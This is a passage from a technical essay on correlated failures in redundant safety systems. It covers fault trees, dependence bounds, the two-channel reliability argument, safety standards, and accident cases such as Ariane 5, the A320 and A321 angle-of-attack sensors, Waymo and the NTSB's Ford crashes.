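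### Rain, night and borrowed numbers

For a learned component, the beta factor depends partly on the inputs. Suppose a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 0.02% of pedestrians on dry roads and share 1% of those misses. In rain, each misses 1% of pedestrians, and they share 30% of those misses. Their overall beta factor therefore depends on how often it rains.

| Pedestrians met in rain | One detector misses | Both miss | Beta factor |
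|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.000298 | 0.000032 | 11% |
| 5% | 0.00069 | 0.000152 | 22% |
| 20% | 0.00216 | 0.000602 | 28% |

A manufacturer that measured beta in the driest city and used it in the wettest would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of 2.6, even if it remeasured the separate failure rates there.

It is better to give each condition its own branch:

```
Both detectors miss the pedestrian
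└─ OR
   ├─ AND
   │  ├─ Road is dry                      0.95
   │  └─ Both miss, given a dry road      0.000002
   └─ AND
      ├─ It is raining                    0.05
      └─ Both miss, given rain            0.003
```

Multiplication is valid at these AND gates because the second probability is conditional on the first event. Analysts can reuse the tree in any city by changing the shares of dry and rainy driving, provided that rain has the same effect there. The branches must cover every condition without overlapping, so rain at night needs its own branch if the detectors behave differently than in daytime rain.

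The detectors' failures remain correlated within each weather branch. With 5% rain, multiplying the overall miss rates predicts about 0.5 joint misses in a million. Splitting the tree by weather and multiplying within each branch raises the prediction to 5, but the true number is 152. Pedestrians within one branch still vary in difficulty, because heavy rain is harder than drizzle and dark clothes are harder to see than a bright coat. The joint probability in each branch has to come from tests or from a beta factor measured in that condition.

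Generic values for hardware do not carry over to machine learning components. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2010 Update* (2012) describes its results as appropriate for risk studies of commercial nuclear power plants. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) extends the failure data through 2020. These values reflect how pumps and valves wear out and how crews maintain them. They do not measure how often two networks trained on the same labels fail together, and retraining either network could quickly change that rate.

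A newer method from the nuclear industry might transfer better than the numbers do. *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method* (Wishart, Kiper and Beckton, 2026) examines a way to build causes of failure, such as design, environment and human error, into the alpha factors. For networks, the causes might be shared labels, a shared pretrained model and weather. An engineer could then estimate the effect of new labels without starting again. This would require a record of joint failures with known causes, and no such record appears to exist for learned components.

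### Estimating the joint rate from tests

Bhardwaj and colleagues counted joint failures directly for three pairs of language-model agents working in sequence, with 6,000 tasks for each pair. The first agent always used mistral-small-24b, and the second used the same model, a smaller one from the same company, or one from another company.

| Second agent's model | Both failed | Independence product | Failure correlation |
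|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 36.3% | 14.6% | 0.92 |
| Same company, smaller model | 38.2% | 19.9% | 0.75 |
| Another company | 33.1% | 14.0% | 0.82 |

The smaller model's failures had the lowest correlation with the first agent's, but the pair had the highest joint failure rate because the smaller model failed on about half the tasks. An AND gate requires the first column of results. The count includes any failures that cascaded from the first agent to the second, which is correct if the real system has the same sequence.

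With reliable components, a test may contain no joint failures at all. If the true joint failure rate is *q* and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing none in *n* tests is (1−*q*)*ⁿ*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

If 10,000 tests produce no joint failures, the upper bound on the probability of joint failure is about 0.0003. Two independent channels that each fail with probability 0.001 would fail together with probability one in a million, and the bound is about 300 times that. One joint failure in the 10,000 tests would raise the bound only to about 0.00047, a smaller change than engineers may expect.

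Such a test can easily miss a strong dependence. If two channels each fail once in a thousand tests and their failure correlation is 0.1, the joint failure rate is about 100 times the independence product, but 10,000 tests still have a 36% chance of containing no joint failure. Each channel fails only about ten times in those tests, which leaves few failures to compare. Even if the second channel worked all ten times the first one failed, it could still fail on up to 26% of such occasions at the same confidence level.

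Splitting the fault tree by weather makes the shortage of test data worse. If 5% of the 10,000 tests are in rain, the rain branch has only 500 tests, and finding no joint failures in them shows only that the joint failure rate in rain is below about 0.6%. Developers can run more tests in rain and still weight the rain branch by how often the system operates in rain. But successive video frames of one pedestrian count as little more than one test.

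With three or more channels, the tests should record the outcome of the whole voting system as well as that of each channel. Counting majority misses gives the system's failure rate directly. Engineers then need beta and alpha factors only to predict the failure rate of a different arrangement, or when nobody has run all the channels on the same inputs.

### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

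If only the separate failure rates are known, the joint rate still cannot take just any value. For *m* components with failure probabilities *p*₁ to *pₘ*,

max(0, *p*₁ + … + *pₘ* − (*m*−1)) ≤ P(all fail) ≤ the smallest *pᵢ*.

The Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds limit the probability that all the components fail together. The upper bound is the failure probability of the most reliable component, because the components cannot all fail together more often than that one fails. The lower bound is above zero only when failures are so common that some overlap is unavoidable. For instance, two components that each fail 60% of the time must fail together at least 20% of the time.

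If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, the rate at which both miss the same pedestrian lies between 0 and 0.001. The separate rates alone cannot narrow this range, because both extremes are possible. An analyst who uses the upper bound will never overstate the pair's reliability, but gives no credit for the second detector.

Two-out-of-three voting can miss more pedestrians than a single channel. If each of the three channels misses 1,000 pedestrians in a million, there are 3,000 misses in total, and each majority failure requires at least two of them. The majority could therefore miss as many as 1,500 pedestrians in a million. This would happen if each pair of channels shared 500 misses and no pedestrian was missed by all three.

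Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the bounds are just as uninformative for systems in which every component must work. Four components that each work on 75% of inputs might never all work on the same input, because each could fail on a different quarter of the inputs.

Measuring how often pairs fail together narrows the range. In the car, the camera and lidar share 100 misses in a million, and each of them shares 40 with the radar. These add up to 180, but this sum counts each pedestrian missed by all three channels three times instead of once. If *t* is the number missed by all three, the majority misses 180 − 2*t*. Since *t* cannot exceed 40, the majority misses between 100 and 180, compared with the earlier range of 0 to 1,500. A safety case could use 180 in a million as an upper bound without assuming anything about how the failures are related.

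For larger systems, Bhardwaj and colleagues used a computer to find the lowest and highest system reliability among all joint distributions that match the measured rates. They tested this on four agents, which all succeeded together on 53.3% of 717 tasks. The rates for single agents and pairs bounded this figure between 50.8% and 55.6%, and adding the rates for groups of three narrowed the range to between 52.7% and 53.4%.

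Those ranges treat the measured rates as exact. Allowing for sampling error reduced the lower limit to 24.6% using pairs alone and 41.2% using pairs and groups of three. Because all four agents had worked on the same tasks, a simple lower confidence limit on the observed 53.3% would have been about 50%. The search is therefore most useful when engineers have tested every small group of components but not the whole system.

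### Why pairwise correlations are not enough

Chen proves that pairwise measurements cannot determine the all-fail rate, using two example systems with three components each and four equally likely inputs. The table lists the components that fail on each input.

| Input | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 only |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 2 only |
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 3 only |
| 4 | 2 and 3 | 1, 2 and 3 |

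In both systems, each component fails on two of the four inputs, and each pair fails together on one. Each pair therefore fails together with probability 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so the failures of any two components are independent and have a correlation of 0. However, all three components fail together on a quarter of the inputs in System B and on none in System A. Because the pairwise statistics are the same for both systems, no formula based only on them can give the right all-fail rate for both.

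System A is safer if one working component is enough. With majority voting, System B is safer because it fails on only one of the four inputs, while System A fails on three. Complete information about pairs of components is therefore not enough to tell which system is safer.

The example extends to larger groups by adding components that fail independently of the first three and of one another.

### A dependence model that gets worse with more data

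Analysts often fill in the missing information by fitting a statistical model of the dependence, such as the Gaussian copula. The Gaussian copula predicted lower all-fail rates than Chen observed. In August 2026, Bhardwaj and colleagues proved that a confidence bound from a fitted dependence model can become almost certain to be wrong as data accumulate.

One demonstration uses three components that each work 60% of the time. It compares two joint distributions with the same individual and pairwise success rates. All three components work 39.2% of the time in the first distribution, which follows the Gaussian model, but only 33.0% of the time in the second. The model uses only the individual and pairwise rates, so it predicts 39.2% in both cases.

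For each distribution, the researchers drew 200 samples at each of four sizes, fitted the model, and calculated a lower bound on reliability that should be valid 95% of the time.

| Tasks in each sample | Bound valid when the model is right | Bound valid when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 95% | 36% |
| 500 | 96% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 3% |
| 2,000 | 94% | 1% |

With little data, the confidence interval is wide enough that it sometimes includes the true value of 33.0%. With more data, the interval narrows around 39.2% instead. The engineer could not detect this error from the separate or pairwise rates. The bound calculated without any assumption about dependence was valid in all 1,600 samples, though it was more conservative than necessary.

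Bhardwaj and colleagues chose the second distribution because it was the worst case for the model, so the experiment doesn't show how often real systems behave this way. But in a safety case the engineer has to rule out such a distribution, and a narrow confidence interval does not rule it out. A fitted model can still help engineers compare designs or decide what to test next. Checking it against the rate at which three or more components fail together would reveal some errors that checking pairs cannot.

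### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Multiplying two channels' probabilities can be valid even when both tend to fail on the same inputs, if one of the probabilities describes something other than failure on a given input. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, developed this idea from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Either of the system's two channels can shut down the reactor. Regulators required the primary channel to fail no more than once in a thousand demands. It has about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler.

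Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let *pᴀ* be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and let *pʙ* be the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = *pᴀ* × *pʙ*.

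The last step is valid because *pʙ* is the probability that B contains a fault, and whether it does was settled when its developers finished it. A hard demand makes A more likely to fail but doesn't change whether B contains a fault. The step would be wrong if *pʙ* were B's failure rate, because a demand that makes A fail is likely to be hard for B as well. If A fails once in a thousand demands and there is a 1% chance that B contains a fault, the system fails at most once in 100,000 demands.

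Multiplying *pᴀ* by *pʙ* also requires knowing their values, but an assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be linked. Suppose an assessor thinks the developers are equally likely to have understood the requirements well, giving *pᴀ* = 0.0001 and *pʙ* = 0.001, or badly, giving *pᴀ* = 0.01 and *pʙ* = 0.1. The product of the average values is about 0.00026, but the average of the two products is about 0.0005. An assessor who multiplied the averages would therefore underestimate the risk by about half.

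Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a separate probability *C* for mistakes that could defeat both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement or a fault in shared equipment. The bound becomes approximately

*C* + *Pᴀ* × *Pʙ*,

where *Pᴀ* and *Pʙ* are the assessor's own estimates. *C* has to be large enough to cover every reason for the two beliefs to be linked. They suggest 0.00001, which is also the recommended limit for common-cause faults in British civil nuclear systems. In the example with a 1% chance of imperfection, the bound doubles to 0.00002. Further improvements to either channel could at most halve it again. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, return to the problem of linked beliefs and consider a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

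A learned component could serve as channel A. Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible to support a claimed failure rate as low as about one in 10,000 with random testing, if the test inputs have the same distribution as in real use and someone can reliably tell right outputs from wrong ones. A pedestrian detector could hardly serve as channel B, since nobody expects it never to miss anyone. Evidence for B would include a mathematical proof that it meets its specification, and a single fault found in testing would disprove the claim that B never fails. A rule that brakes whenever radar shows a large object within stopping distance might be simple enough for channel B, although it would cause unnecessary stops, which need their own analysis.

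Even then, the claim covers the whole channel, including its sensors. Littlewood and Rushby mention a 2008 Airbus A330 accident near Learmonth, Australia, in which a poor algorithm for filtering sensor data had no diverse backup. If the braking rule relied on a radar that can miss a pedestrian, proving the rule's software correct would not make the channel perfect. If B used the learned channel's output, as the safety layer in *Synergistic Simplex* does, the claim of perfection would also have to cover the learned channel, which cannot support it.

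### What the standards require

The road-vehicle standard, ISO 26262, allows developers to divide a safety requirement between redundant elements only after they have analysed dependent failures. They have to look for single causes that could make both elements fail, and for ways one element's failure could disrupt the other, and decide whether each is plausible. For each plausible one, they need a measure that prevents it or limits its effects. The standard distinguishes "freedom from interference", which rules out cascading failures, from "independence", which rules out common-cause failures as well.

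This analysis is mainly qualitative, and the standard prescribes no beta factor. An engineer can therefore satisfy the standard with good arguments for independence and still have no number for the AND gate. For learned channels, the search for shared causes would have to include training data, labelling guides and pretrained models as well as power supplies and clocks.

Aircraft guidelines include a similar step, called common cause analysis. Bittner and colleagues describe it as a necessary part of safety assessment that standards often require, and cite the aviation guidelines ARP4754A and ARP4761. The aim is to find events that would break the assumption of independence and determine their effects on the system.

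IEC 61508 requires engineers to include common-cause failures when they calculate the probability of a dangerous hardware failure. Its suggested checklist for estimating the beta factor gives a design points for features such as separately routed cables, different technologies in the two channels and trained maintenance staff. The total score determines a beta factor between 0.5% and 10%. The method is for hardware-related causes, so two detectors could score well on features such as cable routing even if they were trained on the same wrong labels.

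## Incident analyses that assumed independence

Assuming that components fail independently makes a joint failure look almost impossible before an accident. An investigator who makes the same assumption afterward will treat the failures as a coincidence, which is usually the wrong explanation.

### The odds against two coincidences

Investigators don't see most failures in redundant systems because another component compensates. If a car's camera channel misses a pedestrian but its lidar channel detects her, the car brakes and nobody opens an investigation. Investigators mostly see the cases in which every channel failed, and shared causes are far more common in these cases than in component failures generally.

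Suppose two components each fail on one demand in a thousand, and a shared cause makes both fail on one demand in 100,000. In a million demands, the shared cause produces about ten joint failures. If the components' other failures are independent, they coincide about once. By Bayes' rule,

P(shared cause | both failed) = 0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001²) ≈ 0.91.

The shared cause accounts for 10 of the 11 joint failures, so a report that attributes a joint failure to coincidence is probably wrong. An engineer who reviewed every component failure might still reasonably rank the shared cause near the bottom of a list of causes, because at least one component fails on about 1,989 of the million demands and the shared cause accounts for only 10 of those, or 0.5%.

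| Probability that the shared cause makes both fail | Share of each component's failures | Chance that a joint failure came from it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 0.01% | 9% |
| 0.000001 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 91% |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 99% |

Coincidence becomes an even less plausible explanation for joint failures as components improve. If each of two components failed once in 10,000 demands and the shared cause still accounted for 1% of each component's failures, 99% of joint failures would come from the shared cause. If each of three components failed once in 1,000 demands and a shared cause made all three fail once in 100,000, only about one triple failure in 10,000 would be a coincidence.

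An investigator rarely knows how probable the shared cause was. Assuming independence amounts to setting its probability to zero, and under Bayes' rule no evidence can then raise it. A sceptic should instead start with a small probability. If an investigator gives only a 10% chance that the shared cause in the example exists, a single joint failure early in the system's service raises that to 55%, because joint failures are 11 times as likely if the cause exists.

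Investigators can use this calculation to decide where to look first, but physical evidence can outweigh it. If a stone cut the camera's cable and the lidar's motor had worn out, the accident had two separate causes. But finding a separate explanation for each component is not enough to show that the failures were independent. An investigator might correctly report that the camera missed a cyclist because of low contrast and that the lidar missed her because of a weak echo, but overlook that her dark coat caused both.

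The designs in the Ariane 5 and Airbus cases depended on redundant components failing independently, but the official investigators did not assume that they had. The clearest wrong diagnosis came from the fault monitoring on one of the aircraft during the flight.

### Two healthy units that shut down together

The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched on 4 June 1996, carried two inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's orientation and movement. They had identical hardware and software, and one ran as a backup alongside the active unit. About 37 seconds into the flight the backup stopped, and the active unit stopped in the next 72-millisecond data cycle. The main computer then read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket veered, broke up and exploded.

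The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced both shutdowns to the same integer overflow. The software tried to store a number related to horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number had always fitted on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster. Developers had identified seven variables that might overflow and protected four. They left this one unprotected because they wrongly believed it could not grow too large. The calculation had no use after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds because of an Ariane 4 requirement meant to let engineers restart an interrupted countdown quickly, which they had done once, in 1989.

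The rocket could have survived the overflow, but the specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any software exception. In the board's view, this rule switched off two healthy units and came from a culture of considering only random hardware failures. Switching off a unit with a broken circuit is sensible because the other unit is probably working. But when both units run the same program on nearly the same measurements, an overflow in one means that the other has failed or is about to.

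Testing did not expose the mistake because the unit's specification left out the Ariane 5 trajectory. Engineers simulated the complete flight many times, sometimes with equipment failures, but they used software models in place of both inertial units. According to the board, a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 accelerations would have revealed the fault.

The investigators never assumed that the two units had failed independently, although the designers had assumed they would. *Ariane 501* (1996), ESA's summary, lists the simultaneous failure of the units among the first findings. The timing alone made coincidence implausible. If two unrelated failures occur at random moments in a ten-minute flight, the chance that they fall within 0.15 seconds of each other is about one in 2,000.

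The board still checked each unit separately. Telemetry carried failure details only for the backup unit, which stopped first, so the active unit's details had to come from the wreckage, which lay in swamp and savanna. Searchers found both units, and the memory readouts agreed with the program code and a simulation of the events. With telemetry alone, the board could only have inferred why the active unit failed.

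ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* recommends switching off the alignment function after lift-off, running complete tests with as much real equipment as possible, and not allowing any sensor to stop sending its best available data. The last measure could help with shared faults that nobody has found yet, because a rough estimate of the rocket's orientation is more useful than a second unit that has shut down for the same reason as the first.

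### Two frozen sensors against a working one

An Airbus A320 has three small vanes that measure its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. If the angle becomes too large, the wings stall. On 27 November 2008, an A320 crashed into the sea near Perpignan, France, during a check flight at the end of a lease, killing all seven people on board. *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*, by the French accident investigator BEA, states that two of the vanes, sensors 1 and 2, stopped moving in cruise and did not move again during the flight.

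Rinsing the aircraft caused both sensor failures. *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (Albright, 2016) quotes the investigators' finding that workers had rinsed the aircraft three days before the flight without protecting the sensors. Water entered two of them and froze during the flight. Their vanes jammed within about two minutes of each other, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees. The monitoring system gave no warning, which the investigators linked to the vanes jamming at nearly the same time and angle.

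The crew then deliberately slowed the aircraft to test its automatic stall protection. That protection relied on the frozen sensors, which still indicated a normal cruising angle, so it never activated. The third sensor was working and triggered a stall warning at 99 knots. The recordings ended 62 seconds later. The investigators attributed the accident to both the frozen sensors and the crew's improvised check. The Flight Safety Foundation adds that the pilots had no specific training for such flights and made the check at a relatively low altitude.

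One cross-check detected the fault that comparing similar sensors had missed, because it compared two different kinds of measurement. The aircraft estimated its weight from the angle of attack and, separately, from the take-off weight minus the fuel burned. The two estimates differed, and a display showed a message to check the weight, but the crew did not notice it.

Satcom Guru's *737 AoA and redundancy* (2019) says the accident exposed the flaw in majority rule among three such sensors, and notes that two failed sensors have outvoted a good one more than once on this family of aircraft. Another case involved an A321 climbing out of Bilbao, Spain, on 5 November 2014. The *Interim Report* (2015) by BFU, the German accident investigator, gives a detailed timeline.

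Sensors 1 and 2 froze at about 4.5 degrees. The stall protection activates at a lower angle as an aircraft flies faster, and this threshold soon fell below the frozen reading. When the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the computers pushed the nose down to counter a stall that was not happening. The aircraft descended at up to 4,000 feet per minute before the captain levelled it by pulling his sidestick all the way back. At Perpignan, frozen sensors had instead hidden a real stall.

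The A321's computers reject a sensor if its reading is too far from the average of all three. This rule works when one sensor is wrong. But if two sensors are stuck at the same wrong value, the correct sensor is always twice as far from the average as they are. With two sensors stuck at 4.5 degrees and a true angle of 1.5, the average is 3.5, so the stuck readings differ from it by 1 degree and the correct one by 2. The computers therefore reject the working sensor first, as they did about a minute after the autopilot was off.

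This produced a fault message that named sensor 3. The crew contacted technicians on the ground, who suggested looking up the three readings and, if necessary, switching off the data unit for sensor 3. The crew tried this at 8:36, and nothing changed. At 8:52 the technicians compared the readings and wrote that sensors 1 and 2 might be frozen and reporting too high an angle. An automatic message containing all three readings had gone to them at 8:11, 41 minutes before they suggested this correct explanation. The crew switched off unit 2 at 8:59, which disabled the stall protection, and the aircraft handled normally again. By then the pilots had been pulling back on the sidestick for almost an hour. A majority vote among the readings would still have rejected sensor 3, so somebody had to check whether the reading from sensors 1 and 2 was plausible.

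The manufacturer inspected all three sensors with the investigators present and found no contamination, damage or defect that would account for the jamming. Ice would have melted long before the inspection. The evidence for freezing came from the flight data, which showed that the readings from both jammed sensors became constant as the outside temperature reached −35°C.

To estimate how likely a similar incident was, the BFU obtained analyses of how often individual sensors had stuck on past flights. These rates are useful, but multiplying them would repeat the mistake of assuming that sensors stick independently. The estimate should instead be based on how many flights had two sensors stuck at similar angles.

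In December 2014, Airbus sent operators an emergency procedure in which crews switch off two of the three data units. This disables the stall protection, so crews do not have to work out in flight which sensors are right. European regulators made the procedure mandatory a day later.

### Two Waymo cars and one towed truck

On 11 December 2023, a driverless Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards at an angle, across a turn lane and a traffic lane. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), both cars' software made the same error, wrongly predicting where the pickup would go because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions.

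The two cars were identical copies in a fleet, each responsible for its own safety. Neither was a backup for the other, so the second collision was not a failure of redundancy. Dependence between redundant parts makes the system fail more often, whereas dependence between copies in a fleet makes failures happen together without changing their average number.

KRTV's *Waymo issues recall after two self-driving cars hit the same truck* reports a recall of up to 444 vehicles. Suppose each of 444 cars has a one in a thousand chance of failing on any given day. The average is 0.444 failures a day whether or not the failures are related. If they are independent, more than two cars fail on about one day in a hundred. If they all have one shared trigger, all 444 cars fail on one day in a thousand and none fail on the other days. An insurer or an emergency service would care about this difference.

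An analyst would also be wrong to treat two such collisions as independent evidence about the fleet's crash rate. Both involved the same unusual truck and the same version of the software, so they are weaker evidence of how often such crashes occur than two unrelated collisions would be. But the second collision is strong evidence that the error was repeatable. Waymo updated the software across its fleet between 20 December and 12 January. Until a car received the update, it could have made the same mistake, even with no collision on its record. Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the company ever treated the two collisions as unrelated.

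### A driver and a car that both fail to brake

A person supervising an automated system is also a redundant component. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes that killed three people in early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was steering and controlling its own speed at night while the driver was supposed to watch the road. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 miles per hour, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered away before impact.

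The stationary vehicles, darkness and high speed probably put both situations beyond the capabilities of the Ford's collision-avoidance system. Neither driver was watching closely enough to compensate. One was using the car's touchscreen, and the other was impaired and probably using a phone. The driver-monitoring camera, a further layer of protection, did not prevent this because brief glances at the road reset its timer and it could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object held in front of it.

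The driver and the braking system were not independent layers, because the automation affected the driver. The NTSB determined that the second driver's distraction stemmed partly from overreliance on the hands-free system. Suppose a driver who is steering overlooks one stopped car in 1,000, but a driver who is supervising automation overlooks one in 50. Multiplying the first rate by the braking system's miss rate would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of 20, even if both measurements were accurate.

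The investigators did not attribute the crashes to a careless driver and an unrelated technical limit. They also criticised how Ford combined the functions, for example by letting drivers disable automatic emergency braking. The case involves dependence between a person and a machine, so it is only indirect evidence about pairs of trained networks.

### Agreement mistaken for correctness

The computers on the A321 treated agreement between two sensors as evidence that both were right. Some early researchers on N-version programming made the same assumption when they tested software. Knight and Leveson cite two studies, by Ramamoorthy and colleagues and by Dahll and Lahti, in which the researchers ran two versions of a program and accepted any output the versions agreed on, without checking it independently.

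Comparing the outputs of two versions was attractive because working out the correct output by hand is slow and expensive for real-time software. A computer can run a huge number of tests and flag only the disagreements. But two versions that always gave the same wrong answer would pass every test, so the method works only if versions rarely make the same mistake, which was the assumption that needed testing.

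Testing redundant components by checking whether they agree can remove the benefit of redundancy. Suppose two detectors each miss 1,000 of a million pedestrians, with a failure correlation of 0.1. They disagree about 1,798 pedestrians and both miss another 101. If the developers fix every disagreement and change nothing else, each detector becomes about ten times as reliable, but both still miss the same 101 pedestrians. The failure correlation rises to 1, so the second detector is useless as a backup, even though the two agree on all million tests.

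Knight and Leveson had a milder version of this problem, because they judged their 27 programs against a 28th. They conceded that they would have missed a fault common to all 28, but pointed out that such a fault could only have strengthened their conclusion by adding coincident failures. Someone arguing that components fail independently can't use this defence, because every hidden shared failure is evidence against that claim. There was already reason for caution in the 1980s, when they cited a report by Taylor that about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe contained common faults.

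### Investigating a joint failure

If a car hits a cyclist in a dark coat on a wet evening after its camera and lidar channels both failed to report her, the investigator should first secure each channel's raw input, output and exact software version. The car's combined picture of the road alone cannot show whether a channel missed the cyclist or a later stage discarded the detection.

The next step is to replay the recorded input through each channel separately. A network with fixed weights should miss the cyclist again. If it doesn't, the investigator should suspect the hardware, the timing or an incomplete recording. Running the lidar channel without the camera's output also tests for a cascade, since the lidar may then detect the cyclist. A language model that samples its answers needs many replays, because one success may be luck. For physical sensors, the replay has to reproduce the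 conditions of the incident, as the inspection of the A321's sensors illustrates.

The investigator should then vary the scene, one thing at a time. Suppose that in 200 versions with different positions and distances, the camera misses the cyclist in 80, the lidar in 70, and both in 60. If the misses were independent, we would expect 80 × 70 / 200 = 28 joint misses. With the road spray removed from the same 200 versions, the camera misses her in 30, the lidar in 25, and both in five, compared with about four expected. Spray would then explain most of the overlap. If a lighter coat had the same effect, the coat would be a second shared cause. Edited images can introduce errors, so some of the variations should be real recordings. These counts help to find the cause but should not be used in a fault tree, because 200 scenes built around one accident are not a sample of normal driving.

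To see whether the accident was part of a pattern, investigators can check past logs for how often the lidar also failed when the camera failed. The search has to include occasions when one channel failed and the other compensated. The estimate should exclude the accident, which is being investigated only because both channels failed. Even if the logs contain 19 other camera failures and the lidar worked every time, the lidar could still fail in up to about 15% of camera failures, at 95% confidence.

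When redundant components miss the same thing, the logs show no disagreement between them, so investigators should also search outside records such as police reports and insurance claims. The NTSB found that the crash data Ford's cars transmitted did not directly include airbag deployment, and that manufacturers could learn of crashes late. A search of Ford's data alone might therefore have missed crashes.

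Investigators should trace what the channels have in common, including training data, labelling instructions, pretrained models, suppliers and maintenance. The A321's three sensors had the same part number and manufacturer, and the sensors at Perpignan had been through the same careless rinse. A shared factor did not necessarily cause the failure. If investigators suspect that both channels missed a cyclist because their training sets omitted cyclists in dark clothes, the developers can add such examples to one set, retrain that channel and replay the scene. The explanation becomes much more convincing if the retrained channel detects the cyclist and a control version, retrained without the new examples, still misses her.

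Finally, the engineers should recompute the fault tree with the shared cause included, or with a measured joint failure rate. In the two-component example, the joint failure probability rises from one in a million to 11 in a million. A repair that removes 90% of the shared failures reduces it to about two in a million, still twice the original estimate. If the same pair appears under other AND gates or in other products, those calculations need the same correction.

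### Confirmation from a related model

Investigators may use another model to decide, for example, whether a cyclist was visible in a recording or whether a program's output was wrong. If that model is related to the one that failed, it may repeat the mistake, just as language-model judges tend to give higher scores to models that resemble them.

Suppose an investigator thinks a disputed output has a 50% chance of being correct, and a checking model approves 95% of correct outputs. If the checker is related to the model that produced the output and also approves 60% of that model's wrong outputs, its approval raises that chance only to about 61%. Approval from an unrelated checker that approved only 5% of wrong outputs would raise it to 95%. The related checker's disapproval is still informative, since it lowers the chance to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.40), or about 11%, compared with 5% for the unrelated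 checker.

A related model can help investigators find errors, but they should not use it to clear a component or to confirm that two failures were unrelated. Those conclusions require evidence from outside the models' shared history, such as a person's examination of the raw recording, a measurement at the scene or, as with the A320 at Perpignan, the weight of the fuel.
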